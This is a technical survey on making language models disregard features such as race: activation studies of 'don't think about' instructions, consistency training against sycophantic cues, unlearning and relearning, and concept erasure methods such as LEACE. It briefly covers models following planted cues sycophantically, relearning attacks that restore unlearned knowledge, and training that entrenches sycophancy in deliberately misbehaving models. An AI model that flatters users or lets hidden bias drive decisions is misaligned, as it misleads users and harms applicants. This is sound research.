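### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

Reading activations while the model writes about an unrelated subject avoids some of these problems, because the concept's name is not among the tokens being written. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy a sentence and, while copying, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured how closely the activations at the copied words matched the concept direction for aquariums, using the directions for other unrelated words as a baseline.

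All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most still represented it above the baseline. This difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, but some of it remained in the older Claude 3 models. The newer models were better at representing a word without moving towards saying it.

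The models were responding to the instruction, not just to the word "don't". Sentences such as "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference from their positive versions, or none. But Lindsey compared the concept's representation with those of other words, so it is unclear whether "don't think about aquariums" is any worse than simply mentioning aquariums.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this with later Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found a direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They then checked whether the target word's direction ever stood out most while the model copied an unrelated sentence. It almost never did when the prompt left the target out, but it did in most trials when the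 prompt merely mentioned the target. Telling the model "do not think about" the target had about the same result as merely mentioning it.

Telling the model that the target was irrelevant to the task worked better. In two of the three types of task, this made the target stand out much less often than a bare mention did, in every model tested. This suggests that a disregard instruction should call the feature irrelevant rather than forbid the model to think about it, although the experiment did not involve any decisions.

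The result also depends on a new way of reading activations. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher accepts the paper's key claims and expects the method to be useful but limited in practice. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) used another measure to test 25 models with public weights in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. In most of the models, an instruction not to think about a concept left it at about the same level as no instruction did, with a weak trace in some.

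### Why one study found a rebound

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reported in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling models not to mention a word makes them more likely to produce it. They gave nine models prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one. In eight of the models, this probability was highest soon after the instruction and fell as the other text got longer. In the ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction barely raised the probability.

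This result may not contradict Lindsey's, because the two studies make different comparisons. Lindsey found that models represent a word less when told not to think about it than when told to think about it. Mann and colleagues mainly compared the word's probability shortly after a prohibition with its probability long after the same prohibition. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so "sheep" might become less probable with distance even if the prompt had said "I like sheep". Showing that the prohibition causes the rebound would require a comparison with a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding the word.

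The studies also measured different things. A model can represent sheep strongly and still be very unlikely to write the word. This happened in the newer Claude models, where the representation faded before the last layer. Several of the models Mann and colleagues tested, such as GPT-2 Small, had never been trained to follow instructions, so "do not mention" may have done little more than introduce the word.

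Mann and colleagues also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 30 percent of the heads lowered the forbidden word's probability and 27 percent raised it. The strongest heads of both kinds were in the middle layers. This fits the idea that some components copy recent words and others suppress them. If so, a word would become more or less likely depending on which components have the larger effect in a given prompt. This is also consistent with the instruction backfiring on only some of Rana's questions.

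### Information a model holds but does not use

The fact that a probe can still read a concept after the instruction does not prove that the concept still influences the model. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test for this influence by changing the concept in the activations, and they acknowledge that their results leave open what role the concept plays.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in its activations at the words of the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally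 readable in the activations during all these tasks, but changing it affected only some of them.

The model continued in Spanish, so it must have used information about the passage's language in some form that the exchange did not alter. The readable copy of that information had no effect on this task. Therefore, if a probe can read "Black" from a loan model's activations, this doesn't show that race affected the decision. Race may still have had an effect even if changing that one direction leaves the decision the same.

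A model may need to represent a concept in order to avoid it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that hinted at a country, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country that the sentence did not describe. When they removed the direction for "France" from layers around the middle of the model, the probability that it wrongly answered "France" rose about fivefold. Removing it from those layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. In later layers, removing the direction made "France" less likely as an answer to either question.

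The early representation of France therefore helped the model avoid saying it, while the later one helped the model say it. Some of what the probes detected in Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiment could likewise have been helping the model comply. An instruction that removed every trace of the concept might then work less well, because the model could no longer identify what to leave out.

### Avoiding a word and disregarding a fact

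A model can represent a word and still avoid saying it by lowering the word's probability just before the answer, as the last layers did in Rana's experiment. This method can't keep race out of a loan decision, because "yes" and "no" are both allowed answers and neither shows whether race contributed to it. Making the word "Black" less probable would not undo any effect race has already had on how the model represents the applicant's missed payments.

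A test for forbidden words would therefore pass a model that rejects an applicant because of his race without mentioning it, but fail one that writes that it is setting his race aside and then does so.

An instruction to ignore a feature also usually doesn't name the specific information to ignore. "Do not mention white bear" names the exact concept to avoid, but "ignore the applicant's race" names only the topic, and the model learns from the application that this applicant is Black. If the instruction makes race more prominent in the activations, it does so for Black and white applicants alike, and even for applicants whose race the application never states. That could shift every decision without widening the gap between groups. Similarly, Christian and Mazor found that instructions mostly reduced the gaps but moved decisions further from the blinded baseline, although this could have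 other causes. Making race more prominent could also lead the model to give more weight to the application's information about race, which would widen the gap. The white bear experiments don't show which of these happens, because none of them measured a decision about a person.

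## Fine-tuning a model to disregard a feature

Fine-tuning can change how a model handles a statement of race from the first layer on, which an instruction at the end of a prompt cannot do. But the developer's choice of what to reward in training affects what the model learns to ignore.

### How the training works

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the examples a model learns from. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) traces it to work on gender bias by Zmigrod and colleagues in 2019. A bank using it would add a copy of each past loan application to its training data, with the race changed and the decision kept the same. Stated race does not help predict the decision in the enlarged dataset, so training does not reward the model for using it. The model can still use proxies for race, such as addresses, and it still learns any unfairness that entered the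 old decisions through those proxies.

Consistency training changes what the model is penalized for. Developers give it two versions of the same application and penalize it when its answers differ:

loss = D( P(answer | x, a), P(answer | x, a′) )

P stands for the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. D is zero when they are identical. A model could make D zero by approving everyone, so developers combine this loss with another that rewards good decisions.

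Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a variant that compares the model with its own answer to a clean prompt, one without the unwanted text. The model first writes an answer y to the clean prompt. Developers then train it to write the same answer when the prompt includes the unwanted text, such as a user's opinion:

loss = −Σ ln P(yₜ | full prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

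Here yₜ is the answer's token number t, and the sum runs over all its tokens. Irpan and colleagues also tried matching activations instead of answers:

loss = average of ‖h(full prompt) − h(clean prompt)‖²

The average covers every layer and every token that the two prompts share after the unwanted text. The clean activations come from the model before training and stay fixed.

Fine-tuning a model to give the same score for two races reduces the group gap, but both scores can still drift together away from the blinded baseline, which is the score the model gives when the prompt omits race. Fine-tuning the model to match that baseline should also reduce this drift, but it copies any faults in the baseline. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

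Preference training shows the model a good answer g and a bad answer b to the same prompt. A widely used version is direct preference optimization, whose loss *BiasGuard* (2025) writes out:

loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(P_new(g) / P_old(g)) − ln(P_new(b) / P_old(b)) ] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss discourages the new model from departing from the old one. The loss falls as the new model makes the good answer more likely, and the bad one less likely, than the old model did. Irpan and colleagues used the model's answer to the clean prompt as g and its answer to the prompt with the unwanted text as b.

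The tests used multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. Google's small Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49 percent of the time before training and 64 percent after training on activations. Preference training was very effective on this model, but it did worse than the other methods on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Whether the training carries over to other cues

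A model might learn to ignore only one kind of text in one place. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this with cues, meaning text such as "I believe the answer is B" that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 questions with four kinds of consistency training: matching answers, matching activations, matching attention patterns, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers and a reward makes some of them more likely in future. Here the reward favored choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue.

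All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. On Gemma, matching answers and reinforcement learning removed at least three quarters of the suggestions' effect, and the other two removed about half. On Llama, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of it.

The benefit was smaller for five kinds of cue that the training had not included, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation. It also depended on the cue's position, which in training was always before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the cue to the end of the prompt, matching activations or attention removed less than a tenth of its effect in either model. Cues at the end might have a stronger effect to begin with, so they also compared cues that the original Llama had followed about equally often. Matching activations removed 82 percent of the effect when these cues came before the answer options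 and 17 percent when they came after. The benefit of reinforcement learning on Llama depended much less on position.

If a bank trained its model on forms with race in the first line, the training might therefore do little to stop race from affecting decisions when a loan officer mentions it in a closing note. Varying the position during training helps, but it can make the training less effective at some positions. When Gupta and colleagues varied the position while matching answers, the training also worked for cues at the end, but on Llama it became half as effective for cues at the start.

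Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is acceptable when training a loan model to ignore race, because the bank doesn't want any applicant's race to influence the decision, but it is a problem for information that is sometimes useful, such as a user's opinion on a factual question.

Some of the benefit may be unrelated to the cues. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on their own answers to prompts that contained no cue. On Gemma, this produced two thirds of the reduction in cue-following that training on matching answers had produced for the trained cue. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more.

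### Making a cue useless

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers instead of matching ones. Their training questions claimed that most people chose a certain option. The claim was right half the time, so the model could gain nothing by always following or always opposing it. The model also received a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one.

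The table shows how often, as a percentage, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer with and without a cue that favored the wrong option. For the order of options, it compares answers after the options were swapped so that the correct one came second. "Supervised" means fine-tuning on written examples of correct reasoning.

| Cue | No remedy | Instruction | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
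| Majority opinion (trained) | 63.6 | 61.4 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| Irrelevant information | 40.6 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 79.7 |
| Expert opinion | 68.5 | 70.3 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Order of options | 38.6 | 42.6 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

Reinforcement learning did best on three of the four cues, and it protected the model from majority opinion much better than the instruction did. The benefit carried over unevenly to the other cues. Consistency nearly doubled when the cue was irrelevant information, but the gain for expert opinion was small enough that it could be chance on a test set of 432 questions, and there was no gain for the order of options.

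The position of the text may explain part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the majority claim and the irrelevant information both came after the answer options, while the expert opinion appeared elsewhere. Given what Gupta and colleagues found, the model may have learned partly to discount text that follows the answer options.

It was important to balance right and wrong claims in the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong claims, the model resisted them slightly better, at 84.2 percent, but its consistency when the claim was right fell from 90.4 to 71.2 percent. The model had learned to count the majority's support against a claim instead of ignoring it. GPT-4.1 overcorrected in the same way when users told it not to take their side.

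### Race and gender

Requests for career advice, unlike factual questions, have no correct answer that training can reward. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used pairs of such requests that differed only in race or gender. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that never referred to a person.

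They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards from a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The answers became more helpful, but the racial and gender gaps on Tamkin and colleagues' yes/no decisions grew, partly because the reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

One remedy penalized the model for giving different probabilities to the next word under the two prompts. This worked well on yes/no and multiple-choice tests but less well on longer answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", a model trained this way listed being a champion of inclusion among her duties, but it didn't list this for a male executive. The two answers began alike and became less similar as the model wrote.

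Another remedy compared rewards instead of words:

loss = ½ (μ − μ′)²

Here μ is the average reward for answers to one version of the prompt and μ′ is the average for the other. Two answers can then differ in wording as long as they are equally good. But the reward model might score answers about women on a different scale from answers about men, so in the most successful version, Demir and colleagues swapped the gendered words in one set of answers and scored both sets under the same prompt.

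Three other language models judged this version's open-ended answers the most even-handed, although the judges' agreement with one another was only fair. On the yes/no decisions, the rest of the training widened the gaps, and all the remedies slowed that growth but none prevented it. When the training also included requests where race or gender was relevant, the gap ended up as large as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

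### Associations that remain after training

Developers already train most commercial models to avoid biased answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 did well on standard tests. For instance, when a question gave too little information to tell which of two people had done something, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

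Their other test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. The models had to write either "black" or "white" after each word in a list. The score was:

bias = (share of "black" words that are negative) + (share of "white" words that are positive) − 1

"Black" words are those the model paired with "black", and likewise for "white". Pairing at random gives a score near 0. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", which gives the maximum score of 1. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

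They also asked the models to choose between people. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job, but it was less biased when it considered one person at a time. A model that seems fair when it approves or rejects each loan separately might therefore be less fair when it ranks applicants for a limited number of loans.

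The word test is weaker evidence about race than it looks. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. The training reduced the model's agreement with openly stated stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But when the model had to pair "black" or "white" with words, the share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. With names that suggested race instead, the share after training was only 38.5 percent. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" meant colors, the share was 93.6 percent.

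So the trained model was probably treating "black" as a color. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why it failed to apply its training against racial bias. In a smaller version of Llama 3, replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Making race more prominent therefore reduced the bias in this test, so training a model to overlook race might not. Reading "black" as a color doesn't explain GPT-4's job recommendations, because those involved people.

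### Equal approval rates, different activations

In the preliminary draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for a similar contrast inside a model that makes loan decisions. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27 percent of the white-name applications and 27.13 percent of the Black-name ones, a difference of two approvals. It decided differently in 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

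The prompt didn't tell the model to ignore race. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute the equal treatment to the model's alignment training, which they think taught it to suppress racial information. A comparison with the model before that training would have been a good test, but that version approved every application. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model ever had a bias to suppress.

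Tripathy and Buckmann then averaged the difference between the activations for the Black and white names at the last token of the prompt. This average difference can be called the race vector. Its length grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying racial information before suppressing it at the end.

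Much of the race vector's growth may just reflect larger activations. The vector was about 1 percent of their size both in layer 24, where it began to grow, and in layer 46, where it was longest, so race did not become much more prominent relative to everything else the model represented.

To find out whether the race vector could affect decisions, the researchers steered the model by adding multiples of the vector to its activations. When they added the vector multiplied by 40 in layers 18 to 24, the model denied almost all of the 32 white-name applications it had previously approved. Steering Black-name applications toward the white names had much less effect.

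In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about Black-name applications flipped most easily, so the pattern in Gemma does not point to a stereotype that all models share. Steering did not reliably flip decisions in Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers where steering had an effect, Llama assigned less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering disrupted the model rather than changing its judgment.

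Tripathy and Buckmann also found that altered prompts and a little further training could make Gemma's decisions racially biased. They conclude that equal approval rates can hide a bias that can still affect decisions, and that audits should also examine activations.

### What a model could do and what it does

The strength of the steering matters for this conclusion. If the race vector is about 1 percent of the size of the activations, adding 40 times the vector changes them by about 40 percent. Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activations by the length of the vector on average, and even the weakest steering in the experiment moved them five times as far.

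In the 1,500 pairs, a change of ordinary size altered 22 decisions, with no clear preference for either group. Steering shows that later layers can respond to something in the race vector, but it doesn't show that they do so when the model reads a normal application.

To test whether any difference between names would have the same effect, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These vectors flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by 40 makes a weaker intervention. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much of the difference in flipped decisions comes from their direction.

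The same problem affects another of their tests. They added the race vector from layer 46 at layer 24, where 10 times the vector was enough to flip every approval. They see this as evidence that the late layers hold an amplified racial signal that the model has learned to ignore. However, the layer 46 vector is much longer than the layer 24 vector, so adding 10 times the layer 46 vector makes a much larger change.

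A defender of the study can reply that the bank needs to know how the model might fail as well as its usual behavior. If the model's fairness depends on suppressing information, the suppression could fail on an unusual application or after an update. This concern is reasonable, and the best evidence for it comes from other experiments.

Gupta and colleagues examined a small set of attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. After consistency training, they reset these heads to the values the heads would have had without the cue. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that the cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. The training had weakened the cue's influence but left its pathway in place, and cues in new positions still had much of their old effect.

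Karvonen and Marks found something similar for race in their hiring tests, where adding details about the employer widened the gaps. The mortgage prompts were even shorter than the simplest of those hiring prompts, with only six facts about each applicant. The bank would learn more from repeating the test with full application files than from steering, because any gap it found would be one that real applicants could face.

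### Whether forgotten knowledge returns

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to make a model forget facts it learned in training. If it worked, it could remove what the model knows about the pandemic, giving the bank something close to a blinded baseline for its loan applications from 2019.

A model can easily regain knowledge it was trained to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced the accuracy of the language model Yi-6B on the targeted material from 78.9 percent to 0. Neither rewording the questions nor giving the model five examples of the forgotten material restored the knowledge, but brief retraining brought accuracy back to 78.2 percent. Someone who tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

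*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining a model on separate, harmless data can restore forgotten facts even when the data doesn't include them. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), this happens because most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores.

However, retraining does not always restore unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned five topics. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of them, it could answer only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

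It is less clear whether training to ignore a cue wears off in the same way. When Gupta and colleagues took models they had trained to ignore cues and fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, the models followed cues more often, but so did the original models after the same fine-tuning. After subtracting that general increase, they found no clear relapse in Gemma and mixed evidence of one in Llama.

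Unlearning would not help the bank with an applicant's race in any case, because the model learns it anew from each application.

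## Erasing a feature from the model's activations

Concept erasure aims to remove a feature, such as race, from a model's activations. A developer adds a fixed formula after one of the model's layers. As the model processes each application, the formula edits the activations so that a chosen kind of predictor can no longer detect race in them. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

Most methods try to block linear predictors, which, like linear probes, compute a weighted sum of the activations. The activations have linear guardedness for race if no linear predictor can guess race better than making the same guess every time. To construct the erasure formula, the developer needs the activations for a set of applications labeled by race.

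### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict race from the activations. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every application's activations. The classifier now gives every application the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and remove its direction too.
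4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because the information is spread across many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words. A linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After the researchers removed ten directions built from pairs such as "he" and "she", a new classifier was still right 80.7 percent of the time. When they instead removed ten directions that classifiers had learned, accuracy was 54.4 percent, and after 35 rounds it was 49.3 percent.

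But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers nonlinearly, still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. The method also removes anything else the model stores along the same directions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds to erase gender from short biographies in BERT, an early Google language model that represents each biography with only 768 activations.

### Making the group means equal

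Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that the repetition is unnecessary. Activations are linearly guarded for a feature if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the feature has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. They proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean activations. A loss is convex if averaging predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses, which is true of the usual losses for training classifiers.

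If all groups have the same mean activations, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. For any linear predictor, replacing each applicant's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is the same as the prediction for its mean activations. If those means are equal, everyone gets the same prediction, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the original. Conversely, if the means differ, a predictor can beat the best constant guess by shifting its predictions slightly in the direction of the difference.

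LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal in a single step:

h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

- μ is the mean of the activations over all groups together, so h − μ is how far one application lies from the average.
- W is a whitening matrix, which rescales and recombines the activations so that they all vary equally and none are correlated.
- P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the group means, measured after whitening. With more than two groups, it keeps the part that lies in the space spanned by all such differences.
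- W⁺ reverses the whitening, which gives the amount to subtract in the original units.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no other formula that multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a constant makes the means equal with a smaller average squared change.

The whitening keeps the change small. Suppose a model has two correlated activations, and only the first differs between racial groups on average. Setting the first to a constant would make the means equal, but it would also delete all its other information. LEACE instead replaces the first with a linear prediction from the second. The second has the same mean in both groups, so the prediction does too, and it preserves what the two activations had in common.

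### What equal means leave behind

Linear guardedness can hold while the feature remains easy to identify. Suppose four applications have these activations:

- Group 1: (1, 2) and (1, −2)
- Group 0: (−1, 0) and (−1, 0)

The group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first activation differs on average. The two activations are uncorrelated, which means the second is no help in predicting the first, and LEACE sets the first to its overall mean of 0:

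- Group 1: (0, 2) and (0, −2)
- Group 0: (0, 0) and (0, 0)

Both means are now (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded. But the square of the second activation is 4 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0, so it identifies the group perfectly.

Even a linear rule can beat guessing here. The rule "group 1 if the second activation is above 1" is right for three of the four applications, while a constant guess is right for two. The theorem still holds because it covers convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. A classifier trained in the usual way on these four applications would give each a 50 percent chance of belonging to group 1.

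The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they could compute something like that square and use it in a loan decision. Belrose and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, since earlier research suggests that networks store many features along directions. They also proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Each layer's formula has to be fitted to activations that have already passed through the earlier edits, because an edit in one layer changes the input to every later layer.

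One test scrubbed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from LLaMA 7B. The unedited model needed 0.69 bits per byte to encode new text, where a lower number means better predictions. Scrubbing with LEACE raised this to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that also guarantees linear guardedness raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone. Both methods made the mean activations equal across parts of speech, so the extra damage came from other information that the older method removed.

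### Amnesic probing

Researchers can also use erasure to find out whether a model relies on a feature. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Check that a probe can read the feature from the activations.
2. Erase the feature, let the model continue from the edited activations, and record how its behavior changes.
3. Erase the same number of random directions instead. If this does as much harm, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the feature.
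4. Attach the correct value of the feature to the edited activations and retrain the final step. If performance recovers, the loss of that feature can explain the damage.

One study used nullspace projection to erase features from BERT's activations. Before any erasure, BERT could use its final activations to identify about 94 percent of the words it had just read. Erasing the words' parts of speech lowered this to 61.9 percent, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. BERT therefore seemed to rely on parts of speech.

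A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this property slightly improved BERT's accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across the six grammatical properties tested, how well a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much erasing it reduced accuracy.

### Why an unchanged decision proves little

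If a bank erases race from its model's activations and the decisions stay the same, the model may still have used race. One reason is that nullspace projection and LEACE remove only the information that linear predictors can use, and later layers may use the rest.

Later layers can also restore what an earlier edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes for it on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Those layers may have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces, or from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which the researchers had not edited.

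The model may also have finished using the feature before the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest this for the beginnings of phrases, which BERT may process in earlier layers. If a loan model uses the applicant's race in layer 10, erasing it in layer 30 might not undo all of its influence.

A change in behavior is easier to interpret, but only if the erasure removed little besides the feature.

### The 2025 revision

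*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with more precise erasure methods. The table shows the percentage of words BERT identified correctly, which was 94.1% before any edit. Each "random" column shows the result of removing the same number of directions as the method to its left, but chosen at random.

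| Erased property | Nullspace projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Nullspace projection did less harm than random removal for two of the three properties, so it could not show that BERT used them. In both cases, it applied more than 760 projections to activations with only 768 dimensions. LEACE removed between 12 and 45 directions and did more harm than random removal every time. When the researchers gave the correct labels back, accuracy recovered to about 97 percent for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87 percent for grammatical role after nullspace projection.

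Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between group means without whitening, gave similar results. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying it first because it needs less computation.

The revision keeps the logic of amnesic probing, but the effects are smaller. In the original study, erasing broad parts of speech seemed to lower BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points. With LEACE, the drop was 4 points, so much of the original drop probably came from damage to other information. The choice of method can also change where a feature seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

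Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran each experiment once, all on one old model, but the differences are so large that this matters little. None of this work makes a null result stronger evidence, because LEACE also leaves nonlinear information in place.

### Probes that learn the wrong thing

Nullspace projection depends on its classifiers learning the feature and nothing else. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can fail even under ideal conditions. Even when some activations carry only the feature and predict it perfectly, and others carry only information for the task, a classifier may use both kinds.

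This happens because training tends to produce the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. If Black applicants in the bank's data tend to have more debt, giving debt some weight can widen that margin, even though race alone would classify everyone correctly.

Removing the resulting direction can make a fair model unfair. Suppose the first activation is +1 for Black applicants and −1 for white ones, the second measures debt, and the model bases its decision only on debt. The classifier learns the direction (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). A Black applicant and a white applicant, both with average debt, start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing the direction moves them to (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.4). Their debt activations were equal before, but the white applicant's is now higher, so the model may reject him.

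Kumar and colleagues checked this on classifiers that had no reason to use the feature. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another. Its training examples either all contained words such as "never" or all lacked them, so erasing this feature should have made no difference. But whenever these words were associated with contradictions in the data used for the erasure, nullspace projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

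Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that this classifier relied on negation. Comparing the erasure with the removal of random directions would not reveal the mistake, because the erasure had removed directions that the classifier needed. Giving back the correct labels might reveal it, because a label for whether a sentence contains "never" would not replace the lost information about the sentence's meaning.

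LEACE trains no classifier but has a related problem. If Black applicants in the data have more debt on average, making the group means equal also removes some information about debt.

### Nonlinear erasure

To stop every possible predictor, an eraser has to make the activations statistically independent of the feature. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) does this using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up how strongly many smooth functions of the activations vary together with smooth functions of the feature. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activations and the feature are independent. In the example with four applications, it would detect the group through the square of the second activation.

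Obliviator trains a small neural network to turn the activations into a new list of numbers. The training lowers the HSIC between these numbers and the feature, while keeping their HSIC with the original activations and any task labels high. A second step picks functions of the new numbers that track the useful information but not the feature, and passes them to the next round.

On one dataset of biographies and two of tweets, nonlinear classifiers could still guess gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance after the best earlier erasure methods. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to about chance. When task labels were available, it removed little useful information from the tweets. It removed more from the biographies, though less with the newer DeepSeek and LLaMA models than with BERT.

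Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the activations and a decoder reconstructs them:

loss = average of ‖h − decoder(z, a)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, a)

Here z is the encoder's output, a is the value of the feature, and λ sets the weight of erasure in training. The decoder receives the feature separately, so z can omit it, but z must contain everything else needed for the reconstruction.

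The clearest comparison erased gender from BERT's activations for biographies, then tested how well a classifier could identify professions from what remained. When gender was nearly unreadable, with about 56 percent accuracy, the classifier identified about 74 percent of professions from the autoencoder's output. With Obliviator, it identified about 61 percent if the erasure used profession labels and about 56 percent if it didn't. In earlier studies, classifiers identified about 80 percent from BERT's unedited activations.

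Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the feature, then z keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of the feature, but in loan applications, income and address are associated with race, so an eraser can't both keep an applicant's address and hide their race. In a simulation, small violations of the assumption did only a little harm.

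For both methods, the evidence of erasure is that a range of classifiers trained to detect the feature fail, along with statistical tests in the autoencoder's case. A stronger classifier might succeed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could still hold the feature in something like encrypted form, where nobody could find it.

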